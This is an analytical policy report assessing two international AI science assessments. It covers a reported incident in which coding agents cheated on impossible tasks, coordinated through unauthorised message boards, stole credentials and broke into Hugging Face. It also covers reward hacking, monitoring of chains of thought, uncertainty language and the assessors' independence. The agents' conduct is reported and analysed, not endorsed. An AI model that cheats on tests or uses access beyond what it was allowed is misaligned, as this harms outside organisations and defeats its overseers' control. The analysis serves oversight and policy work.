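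The evidence has further limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the period they studied and could remove non-public information from their text. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack, so METR could not rule out that the reviewing agents had slanted their summaries.

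METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which is the most important gap for the Panel's more serious interpretation. It also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI's researchers did tell the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which partly supports Bengio's statement that the misaligned goals were not an isolated observation. But the claim that training gives agents goals of their own rests mainly on the other research the Panel cites, including laboratory studies, rather than on an examination of these models' training.

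### Misalignment or corporate misconduct

Tucker and colleagues object to the Panel's whole approach. They argue that the system did what its developers had built it to do and therefore did not fail. OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, left some of them no legitimate way to reach it and did not enforce its rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the Panel treats OpenAI's negligence as an unexplained technical problem with its model.

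Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, had made a similar point in July. The New Daily (2026) quoted her as saying that words like "rogue" stop people from distinguishing autonomy from a faulty reward function when an AI does a task it was directed to do and given access for. A reward function is the rule that scores a model's behaviour during training.

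The Panel's members would accept part of this. In the brief, they explain how training can lead to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The dispute is therefore largely about whether to call the same mechanism misalignment or bad engineering. CNAS (2026), an American security policy think tank, calls the incident a clear example of misalignment because the systems pursued objectives in ways their deployers never intended. It compares the incident to a case in which a model prevented sorting errors in a list by deleting the list.

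The critics go too far in suggesting that the agents only did what OpenAI had directed. The agents were told to use one specified weakness in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail. Nobody told them to contact each other or attack another company. The Panel's phrase "goals of their own" also goes beyond the evidence. The test set the aim of getting a passing score, and cheating may have been only a means to it. If so, developers would need to fix how they reward models and would have less reason to fear that agents will invent entirely new aims.

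Tucker and colleagues also criticise the Panel's language. Its members state that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, but elsewhere they compare the agents' reasoning to a pattern from human psychology. The critics regard chains of thought as plausible text generated from training data and warn against reading intentions into them. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had already accused the Panel of obscuring human responsibility in its July report, though he approved of its passage identifying design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

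The warning about chains of thought is sound, but the messages, the stolen credentials and the break-in would be just as serious if nobody had read the agents' reasoning. Chains of thought can also be useful even if they don't faithfully reflect an agent's reasoning. If an agent regularly writes that an action is off limits before taking it, a monitor can watch for such text and stop the agent.

The two sides are easier to reconcile on responsibility than the critics suggest. A dangerous dog's owner may have to pay for a bite whatever the dog intended, and a company can likewise be liable for a misaligned agent. The Panel discusses liability law but sees difficulties in proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. Courts routinely deal with the first two, and a judge who knew that OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet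 in May would have some evidence to work with. The last is more serious because nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

Tucker and colleagues also ask why the Panel chose this incident first. They say that starting with an agentic case treats agents as a new class of risk that needs new technical answers. The choice is defensible because few AI incidents have left such detailed records. But this incident involved a persistent model, impossible tasks and disabled safeguards, so governments would learn more about ordinary use from several less dramatic cases.

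### What would separate the two readings

Researchers could test the Panel's two explanations of the incident by giving the same model solvable tasks. If poor security and impossible tasks explain the incident, the model should mostly follow its instructions. If training gave it a strong general tendency to cheat, it should sometimes break the rules even though an honest solution is available. Researchers could also compare versions of the model saved at different stages of training to see when the behaviour appeared.

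The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's review was not meant to be a comprehensive investigation of root causes. According to The Decoder, METR has said that such an investigation would mean trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and to judge whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes. It could take weeks or months and would require extensive access to the developer's systems.

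The main obstacle is the lack of access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. METR could not run experiments on it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but independent investigators would need controlled access to the model, or to a close copy, to find out which interpretation is correct.

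## How the reports state uncertainty, and how their statements have held up

The UN Panel gave two interpretations of the Hugging Face break-in but did not say how likely it considered the more serious one, so a minister has to guess the probability from the wording. Climate scientists have tried to remove this guesswork with calibrated language, a fixed set of terms for confidence and probability, each with a stated meaning.

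### How climate scientists grade a finding

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's rules for stating uncertainty. Authors first judge the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a finding, and call it limited, medium or robust. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this choice, but confidence should increase with more evidence and more agreement. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two ratings.

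Confidence in this sense is different from probability. For example, a statistician can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The IPCC uses a separate likelihood scale to express how probable an outcome is.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
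| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors should choose the most informative wording, and give a narrower numerical range if they have one. They should use the scale only when they have high or very high confidence in the estimate. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

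The better scientists understand something, the more precise authors may be. If nobody can measure a quantity well, authors rate only the evidence and the agreement. If they know whether it will rise or fall, or its rough size, they can usually add a level of confidence. To give a probability, they need a stronger basis, such as repeated observations, many runs of a model or a formal survey of experts. The chapter must always include a "traceable account" of how the authors reached their rating.

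Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to earlier estimates. They suggest each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it. They also ask for information on unlikely outcomes with grave effects, because risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability.

### How readers misread the scale

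The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether the public understands the IPCC's phrases for uncertainty, first in the United States and then in 24 countries. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, more than 10,000 people took part in the larger study, published in 2014. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports, in 17 languages, and said what they thought the phrases meant. Some saw the phrases alone, and others saw them with the numerical ranges.

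In one sentence, heat waves and heavy rain were "very likely" to become more frequent, which means a probability of over 90%. Most participants put it at around 70%, and only a small minority chose a figure in the intended range, according to Fordham Now, Fordham University's news site. People also overestimated low probabilities, so their answers at both ends of the scale were too close to 50%. In the American study, interpretations varied with participants' ideology and views on climate change.

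Only 27% of people understood the IPCC's probability phrases as intended, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The share rose to 40% when the numerical ranges appeared beside the phrases. The ranges helped most with the extreme terms, doubling the rate of correct interpretations. Printing the ranges is easy and useful, but most people still misread the phrases. Officials who regularly work with the scale may do better than the public, though many of them will learn about an assessment from the news.

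Negative wording can also mislead readers. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, examined the IPCC's preference for "unlikely" over positive phrases such as "a small probability". In a survey of more than 4,000 UK residents, some of the IPCC's terms led people to think that scientists were divided or that their predictions were implausible, according to *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025). This is a particular danger for AI assessments, because some of the gravest harms they cover may be improbable. A reader told that a catastrophe is "unlikely" may stop thinking about it, even if the writer meant a one-in-five chance.

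### What the AI reports use instead

The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues both express uncertainty in ordinary words such as "may", "could" and "likely". The Panel's report has no fixed scale for these words, and the Safety Report does not define them where it explains its scope and method.

In the 2026 edition's executive summary, Bengio and colleagues use "likely" for two claims that differ in certainty. They write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", which is an economic forecast, and that safeguards "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is close to certain because such incidents have already happened. On the IPCC scale, they could have called the second claim "virtually certain".

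The word "reliably" is also unclear in the list of recent developments, where Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. Their chapter on capabilities shows that this means a success rate of about 80%, which they describe there as probably too low for unsupervised use in many professional settings.

Both series list gaps in the evidence. In the 2026 edition, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that researchers have hardly any data on how much AI can speed up AI research. The UN Panel's members name seven areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These lists help research funders, but they describe whole subjects, so readers learn little from them about how far to trust a particular sentence.

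The 2024 and 2025 editions of the Safety Report described disagreements, such as the one over loss of control, in words. The 2026 edition adds numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts gave a 50% chance that AI would answer at least 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by 2027, and at least 75% by 2030. Their median forecast for AI's share of US electricity use by the end of 2030 was 7.4%. In a pilot study, forecasters also estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a good record of prediction.

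Anyone can check such forecasts later, which makes them much better than statements that something "could" happen. But the edition reports the experts' midpoints without their spread, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts thought a score of 90% by 2026 was slightly optimistic or almost impossible.

The OECD contributed four scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
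|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need much human support | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can do longer tasks and correct some of their own errors | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many digital tasks that take a person a month | The doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
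| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and can revise their own goals | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities. A government can still decide on a retraining programme without knowing which scenario is most probable, if the programme would help workers in all of them. But if an expensive measure would help only in the fourth scenario, the government needs some idea of how probable that scenario is.

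The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a single path of short-term, medium-term and long-term developments, ending in self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology". These appear under a heading about possible trajectories, but the list has no dates and no branch in which progress stalls. The forecast is bolder than the OECD's and comes with less explanation.

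Officials who promote an assessment may also overstate how certain its findings are. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, its special envoy for digital technologies, describes the report's account of unequal benefits as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The Panel reviewed existing studies but did not rerun them.

### What "consensus" covers

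People often say that experts have reached consensus when they agree that a finding is true, when they agree only on the range of expert opinion, or when they agree that a text is good enough to publish even though some of them reject parts of it. A government should give these agreements different weight.

Bengio and colleagues include a chart of what "most experts agree" AI can and cannot do. It lists projects lasting several days among the things AI could not carry out on its own in late 2025. They cite no survey and do not define "most". For progress to 2030, they claim agreement only on the range of views, so an expert who expects a plateau and one who expects rapid acceleration could both sign the statement.

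The UN Panel's "broad consensus" is closer to an agreement to publish, because no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell a finding that 39 of the 40 members support from one that 25 support. The Safety Report claims even less agreement. Its disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer, and its introduction says only that the contributors share a belief in constructive and transparent scientific discussion. It would therefore be wrong to quote a sentence from the 2026 edition as the shared view of over 100 experts.

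The IPCC's agreement ratings are better in this respect because authors attach them to individual findings. The UN Panel could do something similar with an anonymous vote on each main finding. It might report, for instance, that 31 members agreed, four disagreed and five felt unqualified to judge. This would take little time and fit the Panel's mandate to document disagreements. Members would need the option to abstain, since a specialist in child safety may have no informed view on chip supply.

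### A calibrated version of the 2030 statement

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, and that there is little expert consensus on which is most likely. The statement is honest, but it covers almost every outcome, so events by 2030 are unlikely to prove it wrong.

To calibrate the statement, an author would first separate the claims behind it and rate each one. The ratings below only illustrate how the IPCC's method might apply.

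| Claim | Basis in the 2026 edition | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can keep increasing computing power at recent rates until about 2030 | Studies of chips, energy and data find no hard limit, but investment may fall | Medium evidence, medium agreement: medium confidence |
| More computing power improves performance on technical measures | The pattern has held while models grew about a millionfold | Robust evidence, high agreement: high confidence within the range tested |
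| AI will greatly accelerate AI research | Agents beat people at two-hour research tasks but do worse at eight-hour ones | Limited evidence, low agreement: no confidence level |

The restated version might read, "Developers could keep increasing computing power at recent rates until 2030 (medium confidence), which would continue to improve performance on technical measures (high confidence). Whether AI will greatly accelerate its own development is unknown (limited evidence, low agreement)." With these ratings, a minister can see which part of the forecast is well supported and where more research would help, and next year's authors can change a rating and explain why.

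A bolder report could say that dramatic acceleration is "unlikely", since the forecasters' medians of 20% and 8% correspond to "unlikely" and "very unlikely". This would give governments something to weigh against the cost of preparing, but the word covers both probabilities, which can lead to different decisions. For example, a $1 billion safeguard that would prevent $10 billion of damage if progress accelerated has an expected benefit of $2 billion at a probability of 20%, so it is worth buying. At 8%, the expected benefit is $0.8 billion, which is less than the safeguard costs.

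The numbers could also mislead. They come from a pilot study, and the event the forecasters considered may not be what Bengio and colleagues mean by "accelerate dramatically". The IPCC's rules would not allow a likelihood here, because nobody has high confidence in the estimate. Giving each outcome the same probability would not help either, since acceleration would get 33% with three outcomes but 25% with the OECD's four, although nothing about AI has changed. It would be better to report the two medians as survey results, with the number of people surveyed, and leave out the likelihood word.

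The IPCC's requirement for a traceable account would help the Safety Report even without a scale. In the opening box of their chapter on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but in the main text they write that it could grow about 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. Fivefold annual growth gives the first figure after three years and the second after five, so the difference probably comes from counting different numbers of years. They also write that models of equal ability could need 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030 if training methods improve at the upper end of current estimates. But the upper estimate is sixfold a year, which would give a reduction of about 1,300-fold in four years. An author who had to show the calculations would probably have noticed both problems.

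### From half an hour to three hours

The half-hour figure comes from evidence published before December 2025. To produce it, researchers gave AI agents 170 software and research tasks, estimated how long human professionals would need for each, and worked out the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. METR continues this work, and by May 2026 the best result on its chart was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about six times the earlier figure.

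Changes to the test explain part of this increase. METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, and in March it corrected its method, which lowered recent results by up to 20%. The effect of the new tasks is easier to see at a 50% success rate, where METR's January table lists OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Bengio and colleagues, who relied on the older tasks, put the best systems of 2025 at just over two hours in one passage and two and a half hours in another. The new tasks may have lengthened the results by half or more.

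Even if the change also doubled the result at 80%, which is probably too generous an assumption, the half hour would become an hour on the new tasks, and three hours would still be a threefold increase. At the 2026 edition's trend of doubling every seven months, an hour at the end of November would have become about 100 minutes by May, little more than half of what METR found. Bengio and colleagues had also projected that agents could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 if the trend continued, and agents reached three hours in the spring of 2026.

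The UN Panel's members give a faster range for the same trend, a doubling every four to seven months. Over four years, half an hour would grow to about 58 hours (a little over a week of work) at the slower rate and to about 2,000 hours (roughly a working year) at the faster one. Governments planning for 2030 should therefore ask which rate a forecast assumes.

The newer figure does not mean agents can replace a programmer for three hours, because METR's tasks are well specified, whereas real projects often involve missing information and coordination with other people. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it had made them faster. The half-hour figure went out of date quickly, but the warning about the gap between tests and practical use still applies.

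### Test scores from July to September

Mathematics scores rose faster than forecast. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The 2026 score is already above the 75% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave as their midpoint for 2030.

The forecast and the Panel's figure may not be directly comparable. The experts were forecasting scores on undergraduate-level problems, while the Panel's figure covers the first three tiers of the test, which include research-level problems. If the forecast concerned only the easier problems, the experts were even further off. But the Panel charts the best published scores, and the forecast may assume stricter conditions. The score also probably predates June 2026, when Epoch AI, which runs the test, published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressing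 errors in 42% of all the problems.

In July 2025, Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier, which the Panel's chart leaves out. The best model at the time solved about 5% of its problems. By September 2026, within about two months of the Panel's report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

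This also casts doubt on the 2026 Safety Report's statement that most experts agree AI cannot solve mathematics problems that need novel insight. It does not disprove the statement, because FrontierMath problems have known answers, unlike the problems in original research.

The Panel's other science test, GPQA Diamond, can show little further change, since the best models already answer about 95% of its questions correctly. If the top score stays at 95% for a year, progress may have stopped, or the test may just be too easy.

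The Panel's estimate of the overall pace has held up better than its individual scores. The Panel uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale, and reports that the best score has risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. The start dates differ, so the slightly lower figure is not evidence of a slowdown.

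### Whether the errors run in one direction

The errors on software and mathematics have mostly been underestimates. Some of this is unavoidable, because even a careful measurement of something that is rising will soon be too low. The forecasts are more revealing because they were meant to allow for future progress and were still too low. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad also came significantly earlier than many experts had predicted.

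Staying too close to earlier values, which Mastrandrea and colleagues warned about, may explain part of this. Experts who had seen scores below 30% may have found it hard to imagine 88% a year later. The expected pace of progress also changed, as the length of tasks agents could complete began to double faster after 2024.

The pattern does not hold for everything the reports cover. The 2025 edition cited a forecast of data centre electricity use in 2026 that now looks too high. High benchmark scores have also repeatedly overstated how useful a system is in practice. Raising every estimate would therefore correct some errors and make others worse. Mathematics and programming are unusual because a computer can check many of the answers, which makes it easier to train models on them. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether the recent gains will carry over to other fields.

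The OECD's stall scenario assumes that existing methods reach their limits after 2025. Results from 2026 are evidence against such an early halt, but they do not rule out a plateau in 2028, for example if investors lose patience or developers cannot get enough electricity.

### How far updates can reduce the delay

The 2026 Safety Report came out only two months after its cut-off for evidence. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, the true length was by then about 20–40% above the report's figure of half an hour, which is a tolerable error. But officials will probably rely on this edition until the next one appears. If that takes a year, the evidence will be 14 months old, and the true length will be four to 11 times the reported figure. Most of the delay comes from the time between editions, so writing them faster would do little to reduce it.

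Key Updates could help, but by early October the Safety Report had issued none since its February edition. The UN Panel's September brief was not meant to replace the test scores in the July report. So neither series has corrected its capability figures since publication. A small team could produce a two-page table of revised figures every three months, which would be more useful for this purpose than another long report.

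Authors can also word findings so that they stay accurate for longer. The UN Panel did this once, when it reported that AI agents outperformed people on research engineering tasks of up to two hours but added that newer systems had since improved, so the results were "a floor, not a ceiling". Bengio and colleagues could have described the half-hour figure in the same way and put its growth rate next to it in their list of recent developments.

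Updates also depend on tests that can still measure the newest systems. In May 2026, METR estimated that the task length at which the best model succeeded half the time was "at least 16 hours". It warned that figures above this level were unreliable because its test set had too few tasks that long. Until someone builds longer tasks, an update could report that agents have improved further, but not by how much.

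## Whether the assessors are independent of governments, companies and donors

Few officials can check a forecast of AI's abilities themselves, so they must decide whether to trust the people who chose it. Euronews (2026) reported that Guterres promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight" when governments appointed the UN Panel. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. Both statements are hard to test, because a body can be independent of governments and still depend on companies or donors. The table divides independence into parts that outsiders can check.

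| | Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Chair chooses the writers | The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General's candidates |
| Funding | The UK and Mila supply the secretariat, and the edition gives no budget | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, with no amounts |
| Secretariat | Nine staff from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila | A UN office coordinates it |
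| Control of the text | The writers and the Chair, who has the final say | The 40 members |
| Personal interests | The edition lists affiliations but has no section declaring other interests | Candidates disclose conflicts to the UN, which has not published them |
| Access to evidence | Public research, much of it from developers | The same |

### Secretariats and the governments behind them

The governments at the Bletchley summit started the Safety Report together, but the UK supplies most of the people who run it. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The other five work at Mila, which Bengio founded. The Crown owns the 2026 edition, and the contact address for questions is at the UK's science department.

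Crown ownership is usual for documents that the British government publishes, and the licence lets anyone copy and reuse the text, so the ownership matters less than it may seem to.

Influence is more likely to come through the secretariat, because its staff help the Chair bring the government nominees to a consensus. The institute also does its own research on AI models, so the writers may have to judge work by their secretariat's colleagues. There is no sign that officials changed a finding. But "full discretion" is the writers' own description, and outsiders could check it only if the writers published the reviewers' comments and their own replies, as the IPCC does.

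The UK could also stop paying. The series lost one nominee when the United States withdrew, but it would lose almost two thirds of its secretariat if the UK did. That leverage gives the UK influence even if it doesn't edit the text, though nothing suggests that British ministers have used that leverage.

Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that member states were unwilling to place the UN Panel's secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and wanted the Panel to draw on the expertise of all the UN bodies that work on AI. But according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, the secretariat is in that office, which has its own policy mandate. The office also helped review candidates for the Panel, and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, promoted the July report.

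The drafting staff answer to the Panel on content, so nobody else at the UN should tell them what to write. Staff can still influence a text by writing the first draft, particularly when the authors are in a hurry. ABC Color's *Maria Ressa* (2026) puts the time spent on the July report at a month and a half, half the time the Panel counts from its first meeting. Members with other jobs would have had little time to rewrite what they received. Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work. Readers could judge that separation more easily if the Panel published who drafted what.

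### Who pays for the UN Panel

The General Assembly created the Panel without giving it new money, and asked the Secretary-General to provide secretariat support "within existing resources". At a press conference, the journalist Sherwin Bryce-Pease said the UN was talking about running out of money in July, and asked how it could support a new panel. According to the United Nations transcript, Guterres replied that there would be many ways to fund a purpose of global interest.

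The Panel now lists as donors three governments and one private body, the Omidyar Network Fund, which is part of the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel does not disclose how much each donor gave, how much of that was money rather than help in kind, or what conditions came with it. They stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that a body that warns about the concentration of AI power relies on three rich countries and a fund that comes from technology wealth.

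The amounts matter because the Panel could manage without a donor that covers a tenth of its costs, but might hesitate to upset one that covers most of them. Conditions may matter more, because a donor that pays only for work on one subject can shape the agenda without changing the text. Tucker and colleagues therefore propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular report.

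Germany, Japan and Spain are donors. Germany has two members on the Panel, and the other two countries have one each. The United States also has two, although it is not a listed donor and voted against the whole list of members, so the donors' seats are not a sign that they bought them.

The Safety Report is no more open about its costs. Bengio and colleagues describe how they made the 2026 edition and name the secretariat's staff, but they do not disclose what the work cost or how the UK and Mila split the cost.

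### Authors who work for AI companies

None of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 Safety Report lists a leading AI developer as an employer. Developers commented on the draft, but the writers decided what to do with the comments. The UN Panel has company employees among its authors. According to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*, Joëlle Barral is senior director for research and engineering at Google DeepMind. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a principal research scientist at a Microsoft lab that uses AI for sustainability, humanitarian work and health.

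Both serve in a personal capacity, but their employers still have an interest in what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes. The Panel's executive summary gives AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind developed, as its first example of AI's benefits to science, and adds that over 3 million researchers use its predictions. AlphaFold would be an obvious choice for any group of scientists, so the example is not a sign of favouritism. But readers should be able to find out whether Barral helped to write that passage, and the Panel does not identify who wrote each passage.

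The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* set out a stricter design, which would have reserved the main expert committee for people with no direct ties to industry or government. Companies would have had their own advisory council, and each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. This would have kept company employees out of the final decisions but still let the Panel use their knowledge of how developers build and test models. It would also have excluded many capable people, since universities and companies compete for the same researchers.

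An employer's name is an incomplete guide to someone's interests, because the person may also have shares, consultancy fees, research grants or ties to a recent former employer. Interests can also be professional rather than financial. Charlotte Stix, who helped to write the 2026 Safety Report, works at Apollo Research, and the report cites Apollo's experiments on deceptive models. Researchers can want readers to take such work seriously even if they gain no money from the citation.

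### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel issued its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, the British news outlet Byline Times questioned the Panel's independence. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic.

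This goes further than the complaint by Tucker and colleagues, which was about missing information. But "ties" can mean very different things. A member who owned shares in OpenAI would have a direct financial interest in the Panel's findings, while one whose university once received a grant from a foundation that also funded OpenAI would have a much weaker interest. The Panel lists only one private donor. Unless that list is incomplete, ties to any other private funder would have to come through members' employers, research or other activities, and the Panel publishes too little about those for an outsider to judge.

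According to the headline, the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The single quoted word could mean that some members have outside interests which the UN knew about and managed, as is normal on a panel of working scientists. It could also mean that the UN let members assess companies in which they had a financial stake, which would be far more serious. No other news outlet appears to have confirmed the investigation, and the UN does not appear to have published a later statement clarifying which it meant. Governments should treat the report as one outlet's allegation about relationships, not as a finding that donors changed any of the Panel's conclusions.

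The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have tried to protect OpenAI in its work so far. In September it said that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and questioned how developers train their agents. But these harsh findings do not rule out influence, because a donor who worries about catastrophic risks from AI might welcome them. Such influence would show in the Panel's choice of subjects rather than in how favorably it treated a company.

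### What disclosure would settle

Tucker and colleagues compare three other scientific bodies that have dealt with conflicts of interest for much longer. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. IPCC authors disclose their interests in confidence, and a standing committee reviews them.

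The IPCC's arrangement protects authors' privacy, but the public has to trust the committee. The medicines agency's arrangement is a better model for AI because AI developers are in a similar position to drug companies, which run many of the trials of their own products and pay many of the specialists who understand them. Tucker and colleagues also prefer individual public declarations, and add that a committee should be able to exclude members from work in which they have an interest.

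Oweke notes that at the IPCC and the biodiversity panel IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides on procedures, including those for conflicts of interest, but that the UN Panel has no equivalent. The lack of a plenary need not delay public disclosure. All candidates had to disclose conflicts before their appointment, so the UN presumably has information on all 40 members and could ask for their consent to publish it.

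The UN already requires more of its human rights experts, who file annual disclosures of outside support. UN Watch (2026), an advocacy group that is highly critical of the UN, compared these disclosures with American tax filings and grant records, and alleges that some experts left out money or donors. Whether or not each allegation is right, outsiders could make the comparison only because they had the disclosures. The episode also suggests that disclosures are of limited use if nobody checks them.

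Even a short disclosure can be useful. Tucker and colleagues state at the end of their article that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and that their lab has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. Readers can weigh the criticism with these ties in mind, and may still find it convincing.

Similar declarations from the Panel's members would resolve much of the argument over the Byline Times investigation by showing whether any of them own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, or take money from people who financed those companies. A list of donations would show whether the Panel could afford to lose a donor, and a record of members who stepped aside would show whether the UN managed the conflicts it knew about. The Safety Report's writers could publish the same information about themselves. None of this would prove whether an interest had affected someone's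 judgement. To find that out, outsiders would need to compare drafts or ask a second group without the same ties to assess the same evidence.

### One scientist at the head of both assessments

Bengio has the final say over the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Panel members Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist, and Bernhard Schölkopf, a German one, were also Senior Advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. If these experts share a blind spot, it could affect both assessments.

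Bengio also takes public positions. At the launch of the UN Panel's July report, he said it aimed to give a scientific basis for decisions, not to make policy recommendations, but according to ABC Color he and Ressa both called for urgent international cooperation on AI. Ressa also called for stronger ways to hold people accountable. Many governments share these mild positions. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer kinds of AI, which raises a more specific question about his independence. In September he said that the Hugging Face incident cast doubt on how developers train their agents. The evidence may well support him, but such doubts also strengthen the case for funding organisations like LawZero.

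Tucker and colleagues say they do not doubt the members' integrity, but they object that the July report emphasizes catastrophic risk and the most advanced AI, which matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. The report only partly supports this complaint, since it covers children, languages and the concentration of the industry at much greater length than biological weapons or loss of control. The choice of subject for the first thematic brief fits the complaint better. The Hugging Face break-in was a good reason to depart from the subjects planned in July, but the Panel would be easier to defend if it published how it ranks possible subjects.

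Bengio's defenders can answer that any leading scientist in this field will have opinions about it, and that his are well known. The Panel's members chose him, and he is one of 40 authors. He has more power at the Safety Report, but his Senior Advisers there include people with different expectations. Acemoglu expects AI to have only a small effect on productivity over the next decade, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton is known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

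This is a good defence against the charge that Bengio imposes his opinions, but the two assessments still share a leader. Appointing a different chair for each would solve that with little downside, and Bengio could still contribute to both.

### Evidence that developers choose to share

Even an assessment with public accounts and no conflicts of interest would depend on AI companies for much of its evidence. Bengio and colleagues begin the 2026 edition with seven key developments. The one on biological weapons relies on companies' tests of their own models, and the one on cyberattacks relies on the companies' security analyses. A third covers the companies' own safety frameworks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the institutions that could provide independent assessments as "embryonic".

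A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to play down danger, but one that wants to impress investors has a reason to exaggerate what its model can do. Readers therefore cannot correct for companies' interests by assuming that every company understates the danger. A report that criminals misuse a product may embarrass the company or make it look vigilant. It is easier to believe admissions that clearly harm a company, such as OpenAI's acknowledgement that it could have reacted sooner to the Hugging Face attack.

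Selective reporting is harder to detect than exaggeration. If a company runs 20 tests and publishes only the 15 with reassuring results, each published figure may be accurate while the overall picture is wrong. Scientists who review only published results cannot know about the other five.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was better than relying on OpenAI's account alone, but OpenAI decided which period the investigators could study. In the press release for the UN Panel's brief, Panel member Qinghua Lu cites aviation as an industry that has learned from incident reporting and independent scrutiny. After a plane crash, official investigators do not normally need the airline's permission to examine the flight recorder. Neither the Panel nor the Safety Report's team has a comparable right to an AI company's records.

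Governments may be able to reduce the assessments' dependence on companies, but only by becoming more involved themselves. The UK AI Security Institute can test some models in more depth than most academics can, and the Safety Report's writers can compare its findings with developers' claims. But the institute also supplies most of their secretariat. A series that cut its links with government to protect its independence could therefore rely more on companies.

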